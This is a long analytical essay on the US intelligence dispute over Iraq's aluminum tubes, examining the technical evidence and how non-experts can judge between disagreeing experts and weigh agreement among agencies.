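DOE's analysts got their limit of 1 mm from Zippe himself. Albright gives a fuller version of Zippe's account, in which the early Soviet rotors had walls only about 0.3 mm thick and later designs about 1 mm. A non-specialist could have asked Zippe the same question, because he was willing to talk and the answer was a number.

The national intelligence officer who oversaw the nuclear part of the NIE later told the presidential commission that DOE had since admitted that Zippe built at least one rotor with a thicker wall. DOE denied ever admitting this. According to the notes to the *Case Study*, a DOE analyst did concede that Zippe's published report was probably all that Iraq had seen of his design. So the conversation with Zippe was good evidence of what he had built, but weaker evidence of what an Iraqi engineer might have inferred from the report.

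A non-specialist could have seen that one important claim was wrong by comparing two sets of measurements, without contacting Zippe. In July 2001 the CIA told policymakers that the tubes' dimensions matched those of his centrifuge. But by the CIA's own figures, Zippe's rotors were at most 381 mm long with walls at most 2.8 mm thick, while the tubes were 900 mm long with walls 3.3 mm thick.

### Prices, refusals and middlemen

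The NIE's majority reported that Iraq had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube and took this as a sign of a special project of national interest. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, most of the intelligence reports gave $15 to $16, and the lowest price was $10. An American manufacturer quoted a DOE analyst $19.27 each for tubes of the same alloy and similar dimensions.

The analyst had not asked for particular tolerances, which could have raised the price, but this does not help the CIA's argument, because even an ordinary tube cost more than Iraq was paying for a precise one. A better objection is that an American quote is weak evidence of what a Chinese mill would charge for 60,000 tubes. But prices varied widely. The Iraqi middleman in Amman told Albright that Russian companies had wanted up to $37 a tube. The *Case Study* cites inspectors' information that Iraq paid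 about $15 to $20 a tube in the 1980s, and US consumer prices rose by about 40 percent between 1989 and 2001. By comparison, $17.50 was not a high price, and it was not evidence of what the tubes were for.

The majority also called 7075-T6 considerably more expensive than other available materials. Engineers who design rockets for the Defense Department told Senate investigators that this was "not correct at all" and that aluminum was among the cheapest materials for a rocket body. One of the agencies that had endorsed the claim was also part of the Defense Department.

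Non-specialists can also check a claim by asking for the documents behind it. The WINPAC analyst told the investigators that almost every country Iraq approached had said it could not make tubes to the specifications. This would have been good evidence that the tolerances were extreme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked for the reports, and the analyst supplied six. Only one showed a company telling Iraq that it couldn't make the tubes, and it didn't identify which specification was the problem. It may not have been the tolerances. Albright found that a firm in Bahrain could not extrude the alloy at all, and the Chinese mill had trouble with the coating. The six reports also showed that manufacturers sometimes missed the tolerances and that in several cases Iraq took the tubes anyway.

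The analyst made this claim to investigators after the war, so no one could have caught it in 2002. But the same request would have worked on claims in the NIE. The majority cited Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the tubes, but the CIA had only one report of it, from a foreign intelligence service. The commission found in its *Case Study* that two CIA officers remembered differently what the service's representative had said. Nobody told the NIE's readers about this doubt.

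A non-specialist could have checked other claims by asking what was normal for Iraq. The majority treated Iraq's use of intermediaries as a sign that it was buying for a nuclear program. But CIA analysts who followed Iraq's trade under UN sanctions knew that it used front companies even for everyday goods it could buy legally. NGIC argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. Anyone could have asked how many tubes Iraq usually kept. NGIC's analyst could not give the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence a production rate for the rocket and did not know that Iraq had once held 160,000 of the tubes.

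### The Italian specifications

An obvious test of the majority's claim about tolerances was to compare Iraq's tolerances with those of the Medusa, the Italian rocket Iraq had copied. According to the *Case Study*, a CIA officer proposed getting the Medusa's exact dimensions and specifications. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002, reasoning that it didn't need the information because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

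The WINPAC analyst, however, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had tried twice to get the data from the foreign government and received nothing. NGIC also wrote in November 2002 that efforts to obtain the specifications had failed. Both accounts could be true, since the dates of the analyst's attempts have not been published and one part of the CIA may have rejected what another had tried. A Defense Department engineer recalled advising CIA analysts in January 2003 to ask the Italians and being told that this was not an option. The WINPAC analyst denied that the engineers had suggested it.

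Even on the analyst's account, the CIA knew it hadn't compared the tubes with the rocket Iraq actually made, and it stated its conclusion anyway. A reviewer could have discovered this without the specifications by asking which rockets the analysts had compared with the tubes and whether that one was among them.

The CIA finally obtained the Italian data in November 2003. The commission described the Medusa's specifications as slightly looser than Iraq's and slightly tighter than those of comparable American rockets, with minimal differences. That is hard to reconcile with the Iraq Survey Group's figures, which put the Italian tolerance on the outer diameter at four times Iraq's. A layperson with the Italian drawings would have needed an engineer to judge whether the difference in tolerance mattered, but could have seen from the drawings that the tube's alloy and dimensions matched Iraq's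 order.

### The spin tests

The NIE's majority reported that a laboratory had successfully spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute. The tube was built to Iraq's specifications and had not been balanced. The majority called the result a rough indication that the tube was suitable as a rotor and said that faster tests would follow.

The test in the NIE ran at 60,000 revolutions a minute, two-thirds of the 90,000 that a rotor of about this diameter has to reach, but it loaded the metal to only 44 percent of its working stress. The stress in a thin spinning tube is ρv², the metal's density times the square of its speed. In an uncut Iraqi tube, the middle of the wall lies 38.9 mm from the axis, so at 60,000 revolutions a minute it moves at 244 meters a second. If the alloy's density is 2,810 kg per cubic meter, the stress is 2,810 × 244², or about 170 megapascals. At 90,000 revolutions a minute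 it is about 380 megapascals, somewhat more than in a thin Zippe rotor, whose metal lies closer to the axis.

| Revolutions a minute | What happened, or should happen, at this speed | Wall speed (m/s) | Stress (MPa) | Share of working stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Test reported in the NIE | 244 | 170 | 44% |
| 90,000 | Normal operation | 366 | 380 | 100% |
| 96,000 | Lowest failure speed in later tests | 391 | 430 | 114% |
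| 100,100 | Highest failure speed in later tests | 407 | 470 | 124% |
| 108,000 | Speed DOE wanted a tube to reach before failing | 439 | 540 | 144% |

The CIA described the faster tests in a report dated 28 January 2003, eight days before Secretary Powell spoke to the Security Council. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the report covered five tests. Four had failed or stopped early because of imbalance or equipment problems. In the fifth, a section of tube had run at 90,000 revolutions a minute for two hours.

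DOE's analysts raised questions, and on 5 May, more than six weeks after the invasion began, the CIA issued a corrected version of the report. The contractor had carried out 31 tests. Only one sample had run at 90,000 rpm, for 65 minutes, without visible deformation. Three more had gone faster, vibrated heavily and deformed. The CIA reissued the report again in June.

One run in 31 was clean, but the share of good tubes may have been higher than 3 percent. The *Case Study* records the CIA's objection that its contractor had not separated failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The objection was reasonable, because a badly balanced machine can wreck a sound tube. But this uncertainty also left the CIA with little evidence that the tubes were sound.

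DOE's main criticism was about the safety margin. Engineers normally spin a rotor until it breaks to learn how far above its working speed it fails. DOE told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that a tube meant to run at 90,000 revolutions a minute for years should survive to about 20 percent above that speed, where the stress is 44 percent higher. The few tubes that the contractor properly ran to failure broke at 7 to 11 percent above the working speed. A DOE analyst compared the CIA's test to revving a car briefly to 6,500 revolutions a minute, which doesn't show that the car could cross the country at that engine speed.

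A person with no knowledge of centrifuges could have asked most of what mattered about these tests:

- How many tests did you run, and what happened in the others? In January 2003 this would have brought out the 26 missing ones.
- How does the test speed compare with the working speed, and how much of the working stress does that put on the metal?
- How long did the tube spin, and how long would it have to last in use? Sixty-five minutes is about one eight-thousandth of a year.
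- At what speed did the tubes break?
- Did you test a tube that Iraq had ordered, or a copy?
- Who outside your agency has seen the raw data? DOE had not been consulted when the tests began and had to rely on the results that the CIA released.
- Would a tube made for a rocket have passed the same test?

The last question shows how little the test results mattered. Every agency already accepted, from basic calculations, that a well-made tube of this alloy could spin fast enough to enrich uranium, and DOE had at first thought the tests unnecessary. A perfect result would have been just as likely if Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets. When investigators asked why the CIA had left DOE out, the WINPAC analyst said that the CIA had paid for the work and added, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

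### What stayed out of reach

A layperson could ask about the safety margin but could not judge how large it should be. DOE itself gave the Senate's investigators a figure of 20 percent but, in a technical paper of May 2003, applied what it called an accepted standard margin of 60 percent. A specialist might easily reconcile the two figures, perhaps because they measure different things, but a layperson would have had to take the specialist's word for it.

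Gas flow was even harder for a non-specialist to check. The presidential commission said the tubes' suitability for centrifuges depended mainly on whether a rotor so narrow could enrich uranium effectively and whether its walls were too thick, both highly technical questions. Oak Ridge found that a rotor that narrow could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's own carbon-fiber prototype would have separated four to five times as much. According to the *Case Study*, DOE also calculated that the tubes on order would make 100,000 to 150,000 machines, enough for eight to ten weapons a year. A reader could check the division but not the output per machine used in it.

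E. von Halle calculated that doubling the leakage in a cascade from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the gas raises the number of machines needed from about 43,000 to more than 65,000. A non-specialist can see from these figures that the leakage rate is crucial, but estimating it for a machine that nobody had built takes long experience, and the specialists disagreed. Some told Albright that such centrifuges could work in a cascade, though poorly, while others doubted that they could be the basis of a plant at all.

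So the commission's phrase fits the dispute over rockets much better than the dispute over centrifuges. It doesn't fit Iraq's intentions, since no document or test available in 2002 could settle what Iraqi engineers would choose to do with a tube that had two uses. But the CIA's argument depended on the tubes being unsuitable for rockets, and a reviewer could have checked that claim before the NIE. A reviewer who found it was wrong could have left the gas flow to the specialists and still known that the case was much weaker than the majority had made it sound.

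Good questions are easier to list after the event. The Senate's investigators, many of them former intelligence analysts, worked for a year, made almost 100 requests for further material, and had DOE to tell them where to look. In November 2002 NGIC published a chart comparing the tolerances of Iraq's tubes with those of two American rockets, to show that Iraq's were far tighter. DOE told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the chart left out another 25 pages of tolerances for one of the rockets, the Mark 66, and that the Mark 66's tubes were more precise than Iraq's. Few people outside the field would have known that those pages existed. Even the full specifications might not have ended the argument, because the Defense Department's rocket engineers thought Iraq's tubes were the more accurately made.

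Knowing what to ask therefore takes some expertise, but much of it is not specialized. Questions about the number of tests, the missing column, the normal price and the reports behind a claim apply to almost any technical case, and an auditor or a journalist would ask them without knowing what a rotor is. The other side's experts can supply the questions that do take specialized knowledge, such as whether an analyst has remembered the weight of a rotor's end caps. A reviewer could have asked DOE and the CIA for questions to put to each other, then checked which answers came with a document. AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, relies on the same division of labor.

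This method works only if the reviewer knows that there is another side and the other side has the evidence. Secrecy interfered with both. The CIA's outside contractors, for instance, spoke to no other agency about the data. The WINPAC analyst later said that when CIA analysts consulted the Defense Department's engineers in January 2003, he withheld the thickness of the tubes' walls because the engineers were not cleared to know it. The engineers, however, remembered being given it. And when an answer depended on a quantity that only the specialists could estimate, such as the leakage from a narrow rotor, a reviewer who had asked every sensible question would still have had to decide whose estimate to trust.

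## Judging the experts when the argument cannot be judged

A reviewer who could not work out how much gas a narrow rotor would lose could still ask which of the people offering an estimate was more likely to be right. Socrates raises this question in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether an ordinary man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the question its modern form in *Experts* (2001) and called it the novice/two-expert problem.

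Goldman's novice faces two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. A scientist can rate colleagues by comparing their answers with her own, but the novice has no opinions in the field worth trusting and no time to become an expert. Goldman likens the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

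### Can a layperson choose rationally?

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind, because the layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons and could not weigh them anyway. Hardwig still thought deferring was often more rational than thinking for oneself, and pointed out that scientists defer too. One physics paper he discussed had 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

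The legal scholar Scott Brewer drew a harsher conclusion about American courts in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). When two qualified scientists contradict each other, a juror without scientific training has to rely on signs such as credentials and manner. Both sides can usually find a witness with good credentials, and deciding whose are better takes some of the knowledge the juror lacks. Manner is a worse guide, because lawyers pay well for witnesses who seem convincing. Brewer thought choices made this way were close to arbitrary, and that courts owe people a better basis for their decisions.

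Goldman was less pessimistic. Novices may lack an expert's reasons and still have good reasons of their own for thinking that one expert knows more than the other. He imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener may well believe the stranger, but should stop on looking up and finding that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

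- the arguments the experts give for their own view and against their rival's
- the agreement of other experts
- ratings by people able to judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past record of being right

Agreement among experts is the hardest of these five to interpret, because an expert who only copies another's opinion adds no evidence for it. A novice can check the other four for each expert separately.

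Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that a person with an ordinary education and access to the internet can tell which scientists to trust on climate change. She has the layperson rank people by how close their training and research are to the question, then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or selective use of evidence. She also counts it against people if they keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. A layperson can check for this without scientific knowledge, but needs access to what both sides wrote. Climate researchers publish their work, but most of the papers on the tubes were secret.

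Some philosophers think even Goldman was too optimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a recent reply to him and his successors, accepts that laypeople have little chance of settling a technical question themselves. It also doubts that assessing the experts reliably gives them a better justified judgment.

The tubes dispute is a good test of these ideas because the answer is now known. The fairest date for the test is mid-2002, when the specialists had been arguing for more than a year but the administration had not yet raised the tubes in public.

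### The arguments as an outsider heard them

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Most of the important statements in a technical argument are esoteric, so a novice can seldom check the steps that lead to a conclusion. But a novice can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the likeliest explanation may be that the first one knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He warns against relying on how quick and smooth the answers are, since people can learn to sound well informed.

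DIA's experience shows how this can go wrong. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, its analysts praised WINPAC's presentation in an internal paper of 2 August 2001. The paper mentioned DOE's objections to the tubes' thickness, length and coating. It also repeated WINPAC's description of Zippe's rotor, including the claim that Zippe had used 7075-T6 aluminum, the alloy Iraq was ordering. Zippe had in fact used a weaker alloy.

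DOE did not publish its eight-page analysis until 15 days later, so when the DIA analysts formed their view, they were comparing a live presentation from the CIA with short written notes from DOE. They had reason to reconsider once the longer paper came out, but they kept to the CIA's conclusion.

Something similar happened in Australia, whose officials had helped stop the shipment. Albright recounts that CIA officials traveled there in late 2001 to firm up support and made a case that people described as compelling. Australian government scientists later obtained some of the seized tubes and grew skeptical.

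Technical training did not protect a listener who heard only one side. In 2002 a senior Pentagon official who was an expert on nuclear weapons heard that the tubes were a perfect size for centrifuges and fitted no known Iraqi rocket, and he concluded that the rocket explanation was bogus. He reasoned well enough from what he had heard, but the IAEA had already reminded the US government that Iraq had once declared tubes for use in rockets.

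A reader who compared the written arguments up to July 2002 would have formed a different impression from the people who heard the presentations. DOE had kept adding reasons and evidence, including a December 2001 paper on the problems of building a centrifuge to Zippe's design from these tubes, while the CIA's papers had mostly repeated one another. The CIA also went on using its figure for the wall thickness in Zippe's design even though DOE's analysts corrected it several times, which is the behavior Anderson tells laypeople to look for.

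DOE was clearly ahead by Goldman's standard, since it had answered the CIA's main argument and the CIA had no good answer to the matching rocket. But an outsider needed both sets of papers to see this. Analysts at other agencies did not receive most of the CIA's papers, so they could not have made the comparison. The policymakers could have made it if they had asked DOE for its side.

### The WINPAC analyst's credentials

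The CIA's case came largely from someone who had worked on centrifuges, so the dispute was not simply between CIA generalists and DOE specialists. Government censors blacked out the passage on his background in the Senate committee's report. According to Albright, he had belonged to the US centrifuge program at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, before the government canceled it in 1985. The New York Times, which calls him only Joe, describes him as a new CIA analyst who quickly raised the alarm about the tubes.

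Both sides had a centrifuge expert and could point to Oak Ridge, so an outsider could not choose between them on those credentials alone. But the American program had worked on machines about 12 meters tall, while the Zippe rotor closest to Iraq's tubes was a third of a meter long. Albright writes that Joe had no first-hand experience with aluminum rotors in a Zippe-type machine.

Some of the people at Joe's July 2001 presentation to the IAEA had worked for years at Urenco, the European enrichment company, where they built and ran Zippe-type aluminum centrifuges in the 1970s. They spent much of the meeting explaining what was wrong with his analysis. One critic at the IAEA told Albright that Joe always gave the "same answer, no matter what the objections were".

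Another official told Albright that Joe had not known about Iraq's earlier orders of such tubes or what they were for. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's own paper of 2 July, in which the agency had considered and rejected the possibility that the tubes were casings for 81 mm rockets. Joe may have known that Iraq had such a rocket without knowing, despite DOE's May report, that its tubes were identical to those in dispute.

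Two senior IAEA officials also said they had learned that Joe went home and falsely reported that the IAEA supported him. If true, this would count heavily against him on Anderson's test of honesty. But the officials disagreed with Joe about the tubes, and their account was secondhand. A reviewer in Washington could have found out where the IAEA stood by calling the agency in Vienna.

The useful questions about credentials were therefore narrow: what kind of centrifuge an expert had worked on, what its rotor was made of, and whether the machine ran. A person could have asked these without knowing any engineering, just as a juror can ask where a witness was standing. The answers would have favored the IAEA's experts most.

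DOE's laboratories also had strong credentials. Many of their scientists knew gas centrifuges and Iraq's old centrifuge program well. In 2001 colleagues at Oak Ridge asked Houston Wood, a University of Virginia professor and a leading American authority on centrifuges, for an independent evaluation. He concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

Supporters of the CIA's view accepted that Oak Ridge's opinion mattered. In September 2002 an administration official told The New York Times that the best experts at laboratories like Oak Ridge agreed with the CIA. DOE officials, including the head of Oak Ridge's intelligence office, told the Senate committee that the vast majority of the laboratories' experts did not agree with it.

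The Washington Post reported in 2003 that the CIA had given Joe an award for exceptional performance. Goldman would count an award as a rating by people who can judge expertise, but an outsider choosing between the CIA and its critics could not learn much from the CIA's own award.

### Doing the work and talking about it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise have spent enough time with practitioners to discuss the work fluently, but cannot do it.

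Collins tested this on himself after decades of studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and a working physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists compared their answers. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two mistook Collins for the physicist. A novice is even less likely to tell a practitioner from a good talker by listening to them, so has to ask what each has done.

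On the tubes, the answer depended on which kind of work one asked about.

| Party | Experience with centrifuges | Experience with small rockets | View of the tubes by mid-2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WINPAC analyst | Worked on a very different American design | None known | For centrifuges |
| DOE laboratories | Knew centrifuges and Iraq's old program | None known, but had looked up Iraq's rocket | Probably for rockets |
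| IAEA experts | Some had built and run aluminum Zippe-type machines | Had inspected Iraq's rocket factory | Probably not for centrifuges |
| Army intelligence (NGIC) | None known | Analyzed other countries' weapons | Probably not for rockets |
| US rocket engineers | None known | Designed rockets | None on record |
| State Department intelligence (INR) | None known | None known | Nothing published |

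Collins and Evans use the term "referred expertise" for skill that a person carries from one field to another. Joe seems to have had this kind of expertise. He would have known what a centrifuge has to do and which problems to expect, so his opinion deserved more weight than a layperson's. His experience would have helped him less with the details of a machine he had never built, such as the weight of its end caps.

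The rocket side had a similar division. NGIC's experts were analysts, and the engineers who designed American rockets disagreed with them when asked. DOE is not known to have had any rocket designers in the argument, but it was right about the rockets because it had looked up what Iraq had bought before. The decisive evidence, a record of what inspectors had found in a Baghdad factory, took no special skill to understand.

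A reviewer also had a good reason to distrust the most experienced experts. Specialists used to good machines may underestimate what a determined country will attempt with bad ones, as happened with Iraq's electromagnets. That was a reason to discount DOE's argument that nobody sensible would build such a poor centrifuge, but not to discount the match between the tubes and Iraq's rockets, which did not depend on what the engineers thought sensible.

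### Interests

If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, a novice should trust the other more. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. This difference could arise without anyone lying, since interests can also affect what researchers choose to study and how they interpret unclear results.

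After June 2001 the CIA had to justify a seizure. Its officers had gone to Jordan for the operation, and Albright describes the excitement at the agency and the consequences of a change of mind. If the container held only parts for short-range rockets, officials would have had to explain themselves to Jordan and China, and others might have doubted the next American warning about a suspicious cargo.

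The seizure cannot explain why the CIA first reached its conclusion, because the agency had published it two months earlier. It better explains why the CIA did not reconsider when DOE and the IAEA objected. A careful outsider would have discounted the CIA's persistence after June 2001 more than its original judgment.

DOE had staked its own reputation in writing a day after the CIA did, but it had no operation to protect. It also seemed willing to believe the worst about Iraq. On 22 July 2002 DOE wrote that Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, Saddam Hussein's meetings with nuclear scientists and a possible uranium purchase in Niger suggested that he was trying to rebuild the weapons program, but it still thought the tubes were for rockets. Anyone who suspected DOE of playing down the Iraqi threat should have found its view of the tubes more credible after reading this.

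The IAEA also had a reputation at stake, since it had overseen the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear program in the 1990s. *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical study of trust in experts who may have aims of their own, asks whether a layperson's position is hopeless when every expert may be biased, and suggests that this is usually the case. It was nearly the case in the tubes dispute, but a reviewer could still ask what each party stood to lose, and by mid-2002 the CIA had the most to lose by changing its mind.

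The question has to be specific to be useful. Albright reports that when some intelligence analysts heard that the IAEA disagreed with the CIA, they replied "Well, he's Egyptian", meaning the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei. They didn't identify anything he would gain if the tubes were for rockets, so they gave no reason to doubt him.

### Track records

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can tell now whether it is correct, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something about eclipses.

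Intelligence analysts seldom get such a clear result, because countries hide their weapons programs for years. The discoveries in Iraq in 1991 were a rare exception, and they showed that both the CIA and DOE had underestimated Iraq's program before the Gulf War. A person who had received classified briefings told Albright that the CIA blamed DOE for leading it to that mistake. The CIA was determined not to let that happen again.

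That shared failure gave an outsider little reason to prefer either agency. The CIA could argue that DOE tended to miss real threats, so its reassurances deserved less weight than its warnings. But one case is not enough to establish a tendency, and the 1990 failure was in finding a hidden program, whereas in 2001 the agencies had to determine the purpose of a tube they already had. A record of how often each agency had correctly identified the purpose of suspicious equipment would have been more relevant, but none seems to have been available.

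Even a good record is weak evidence until it covers many questions. Suppose one expert is right 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and a novice who does not know which is which sees that one of them got eight out of ten past questions right. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that this is the better expert by 0.8/0.6, and each wrong one by 0.2/0.4. If the odds start even, after ten answers they are (0.8/0.6)⁸ × (0.2/0.4)², or about 2.5 to 1. If the two experts have each failed a single test, the odds stay even.

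By mid-2002 the dispute itself had produced a small track record. In its first paper, DOE suggested rocket casings as one possible use for the tubes. DOE found the Iraqi rocket that matched them four weeks later, so the suggestion counts as a prediction, though a modest one.

The CIA's reading also implied that Iraq would order bearings and end caps, but after more than a year no such orders had appeared. Iraq did try to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, which worried DOE as well. A reviewer comparing the two agencies' predictions would still have rated DOE's slightly better.

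### How INR chose

A careful outsider with both sets of papers would have leaned toward DOE by mid-2002, mainly because of the arguments and the experts' experience. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, sided with DOE without any centrifuge engineers of its own. It published nothing on the tubes until 9 October 2002, after the NIE had come out, but it had sent a draft of its analysis to the estimate's authors beforehand.

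INR said in its dissent that it was deferring to DOE's technical experts. The part that the White House declassified in 2003 also gives reasons INR could assess itself, including the very large quantities of tubes and Iraq's unusual lack of secrecy in buying them. Levi wrote that State's analysts added little new thought but "at least had the good sense to defer to the DOE".

Being right once is weak evidence of a sound method, since a coin toss between DOE and the CIA would have had an even chance of picking the right side. DIA also deferred to experts, and it was wrong. A better reason to credit INR's method is that INR did not follow DOE on everything. DOE concluded from evidence other than the tubes that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. INR found the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment" and declined to guess when Iraq might have a bomb, although it thought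 that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them.

INR was also right about Iraq's nuclear program, and DOE was wrong. DOE's case relied partly on the reported uranium purchase in Niger, which INR called "highly dubious" and which turned out to rest on forged documents. A reviewer who trusted DOE on all nuclear questions would have been right about the tubes but wrong about the program.

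INR seems to have accepted the specialists' answer to the engineering question, judged for itself whether the rest of the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and declined to draw a conclusion if the evidence was too weak. This is a sensible way to use experts, because knowing how a rotor works does not make someone better at judging what Saddam Hussein's meeting with his scientists meant.

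The rule is not always enough to decide whom to follow. If INR had applied it mechanically to rockets, it would have deferred to the Army's designated experts, who thought the tubes were unsuitable. Instead, INR accepted DOE's view on rockets too, although rockets were outside DOE's specialty. This choice was defensible because DOE could point to a rocket with the same dimensions, and INR could understand that evidence without expertise in rocket engineering.

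INR also depended on having the right specialists to follow. The NIE stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and officials told the Senate committee that no agency had dissented significantly from that assessment. The presidential WMD Commission found that nearly all the information about the mobile plants came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. INR's own biological weapons analyst told the committee that without Curveball's reports he would have been less confident that the plants existed. No group of specialists inside the government was arguing the other side, and INR was wrong along with the other agencies.

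## When agreement among agencies counts as evidence

Most of the US intelligence agencies that took a position on the tubes thought they were for centrifuges. Their agreement gives a generalist reviewer reason to believe this only to the extent that they reached their views independently. A second opinion is independent to the extent that it could have been different if the first was wrong. If an agency would have agreed with the CIA whatever the tubes were for, a reviewer learns nothing about the tubes from its agreement.

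### Three agencies, one opinion

Suppose three agencies each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, all three say the tubes are for centrifuges, and the reviewer had no view beforehand. If the agencies work independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 percent. If two of the agencies copied the third, the probability is 70 percent, because all three are right whenever the third is.

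Most real cases fall between full independence and pure copying. Suppose each agency is right 70 percent of the time when it works alone, but agencies B and C each copy agency A half the time. When A is right, B and C each have a 0.85 chance of agreeing with it (0.5 from copying and 0.5 × 0.7 from their own work). When A is wrong, each has a 0.65 chance of agreeing. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is then 0.7 × 0.85² / (0.7 × 0.85² + 0.3 × 0.65²), or 80 percent. A reviewer who sees three agencies agree, but doesn't know how they reached their answers, can't tell whether to use this figure, the higher one for independent agencies, or the lower one for pure copying.

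Goldman puts the condition formally. Let H be a claim that expert X already believes. Expert Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A guru's blind follower always agrees, whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of a thousand such followers. A follower who agrees only 80 percent of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert can reach the conclusion without relying on the first, as a separate eyewitness does, or can hear the first expert's reasons and test them against objections the first never considered. Goldman concludes that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its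 members are more reliable or more independent of one another.

### Whether a follower can add anything

Some philosophers think Goldman dismisses followers too quickly. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. He finds some truth behind the principle, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. After a few have chosen the same way, it can be sensible for everyone else to follow, even against their own evidence, so the agreement of many people may rest on what two or three of them knew.

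Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that dependent believers can add weight if they are critical about whom they depend on. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett illustrates her argument with Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checked beforehand that Beth was good at logic, an onlooker who sees him copy her gains evidence in her favor. Barnett agrees, but says the evidence is Chad's good opinion of Beth, so an onlooker who already knew of that opinion would learn nothing more from seeing him copy her answer. On Barnett's account, Chad's belief about the answer depends completely on Beth's if someone who knew hers could have predicted his with certainty.

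Barnett's definition also covers people who have never met. Suppose that millions of people tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, and one woman tells it from the way it moves its head. Each method is 90 percent reliable, and nobody ever misapplies it. If the millions say male and she says female, the odds are even, because the millions all used the same method. Agreement between two people with complementary skills can be stronger evidence than agreement between two fully independent people, because those with complementary skills seldom make the same mistake.

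Barnett seems to have the stronger argument, though the practical difference from Lackey's view is small. For Lackey, someone who follows others critically adds weight because they might have refused to follow. On either view, a reviewer has to find out what would have made an agency disagree.

### The rocket experts

The most valuable agreement the CIA received came from NGIC, the Army's experts on rockets. According to the *Case Study*, NGIC's judgment that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. This was reasonable on its face, because WINPAC's analyst knew centrifuges, NGIC knew conventional weapons, and each appeared to have examined the problem from its own specialty.

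But NGIC had not properly examined its part of the question. Its Iraq analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had not known the materials or specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. He had not spoken to DOE's analysts or read their papers, and he knew DOE's position only from the CIA and DIA, both of which strongly disagreed with it.

In a November 2001 paper with DIA, NGIC objected that the tubes' walls were about twice as thick as those of known small rockets. But the tubes in Iraq's own rocket had walls exactly as thick as those of the disputed tubes, so NGIC's test would have rejected real Iraqi rocket tubes. Its objections to the tubes' weight and alloy had the same fault. On these points NGIC would have reached the same verdict whatever Iraq wanted the tubes for, so by Goldman's condition the verdict was not evidence.

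The tolerances are a partial exception, because Iraq was asking for more precision than it had in the past. NGIC might have reached a different conclusion if the order had specified looser tolerances. But the presidential commission found that when NGIC called the tolerances excessive, it did not know the tolerances for Iraq's own rocket, for the Medusa, or for comparable American rockets.

NGIC also contradicted itself about the tubes' alloy, 7075-T6. In September 2002 it cited the alloy as a reason to think the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. It later told the Senate committee in writing that light rockets of this type, first developed for aircraft, typically use 7075-T6. The committee called the original analysis a serious lapse for the agency responsible for the subject.

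By then others had built on NGIC's analysis. The CIA summarized it in its long September 2002 paper on the tubes. The CIA's contractors cited it, and they and the CIA's analysts relied on NGIC's argument that 60,000 tubes were too few for a rocket program. The NIE then reported that most agencies agreed with NGIC. Someone who read all these documents would have found the same claim in each and might have thought several groups had checked it.

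### One day in September

On 16 September 2002 the CIA also gave intelligence reports and analysis on the tubes to a group of outside contractors who were already advising it on technical matters, and asked for their opinion. In a paper delivered the next day, the contractors concluded that the tubes were consistent with the requirements of centrifuge rotors and seemed inconsistent with those of rocket casings. They considered the dimensions "possibly" suitable for rockets but the tolerances too strict.

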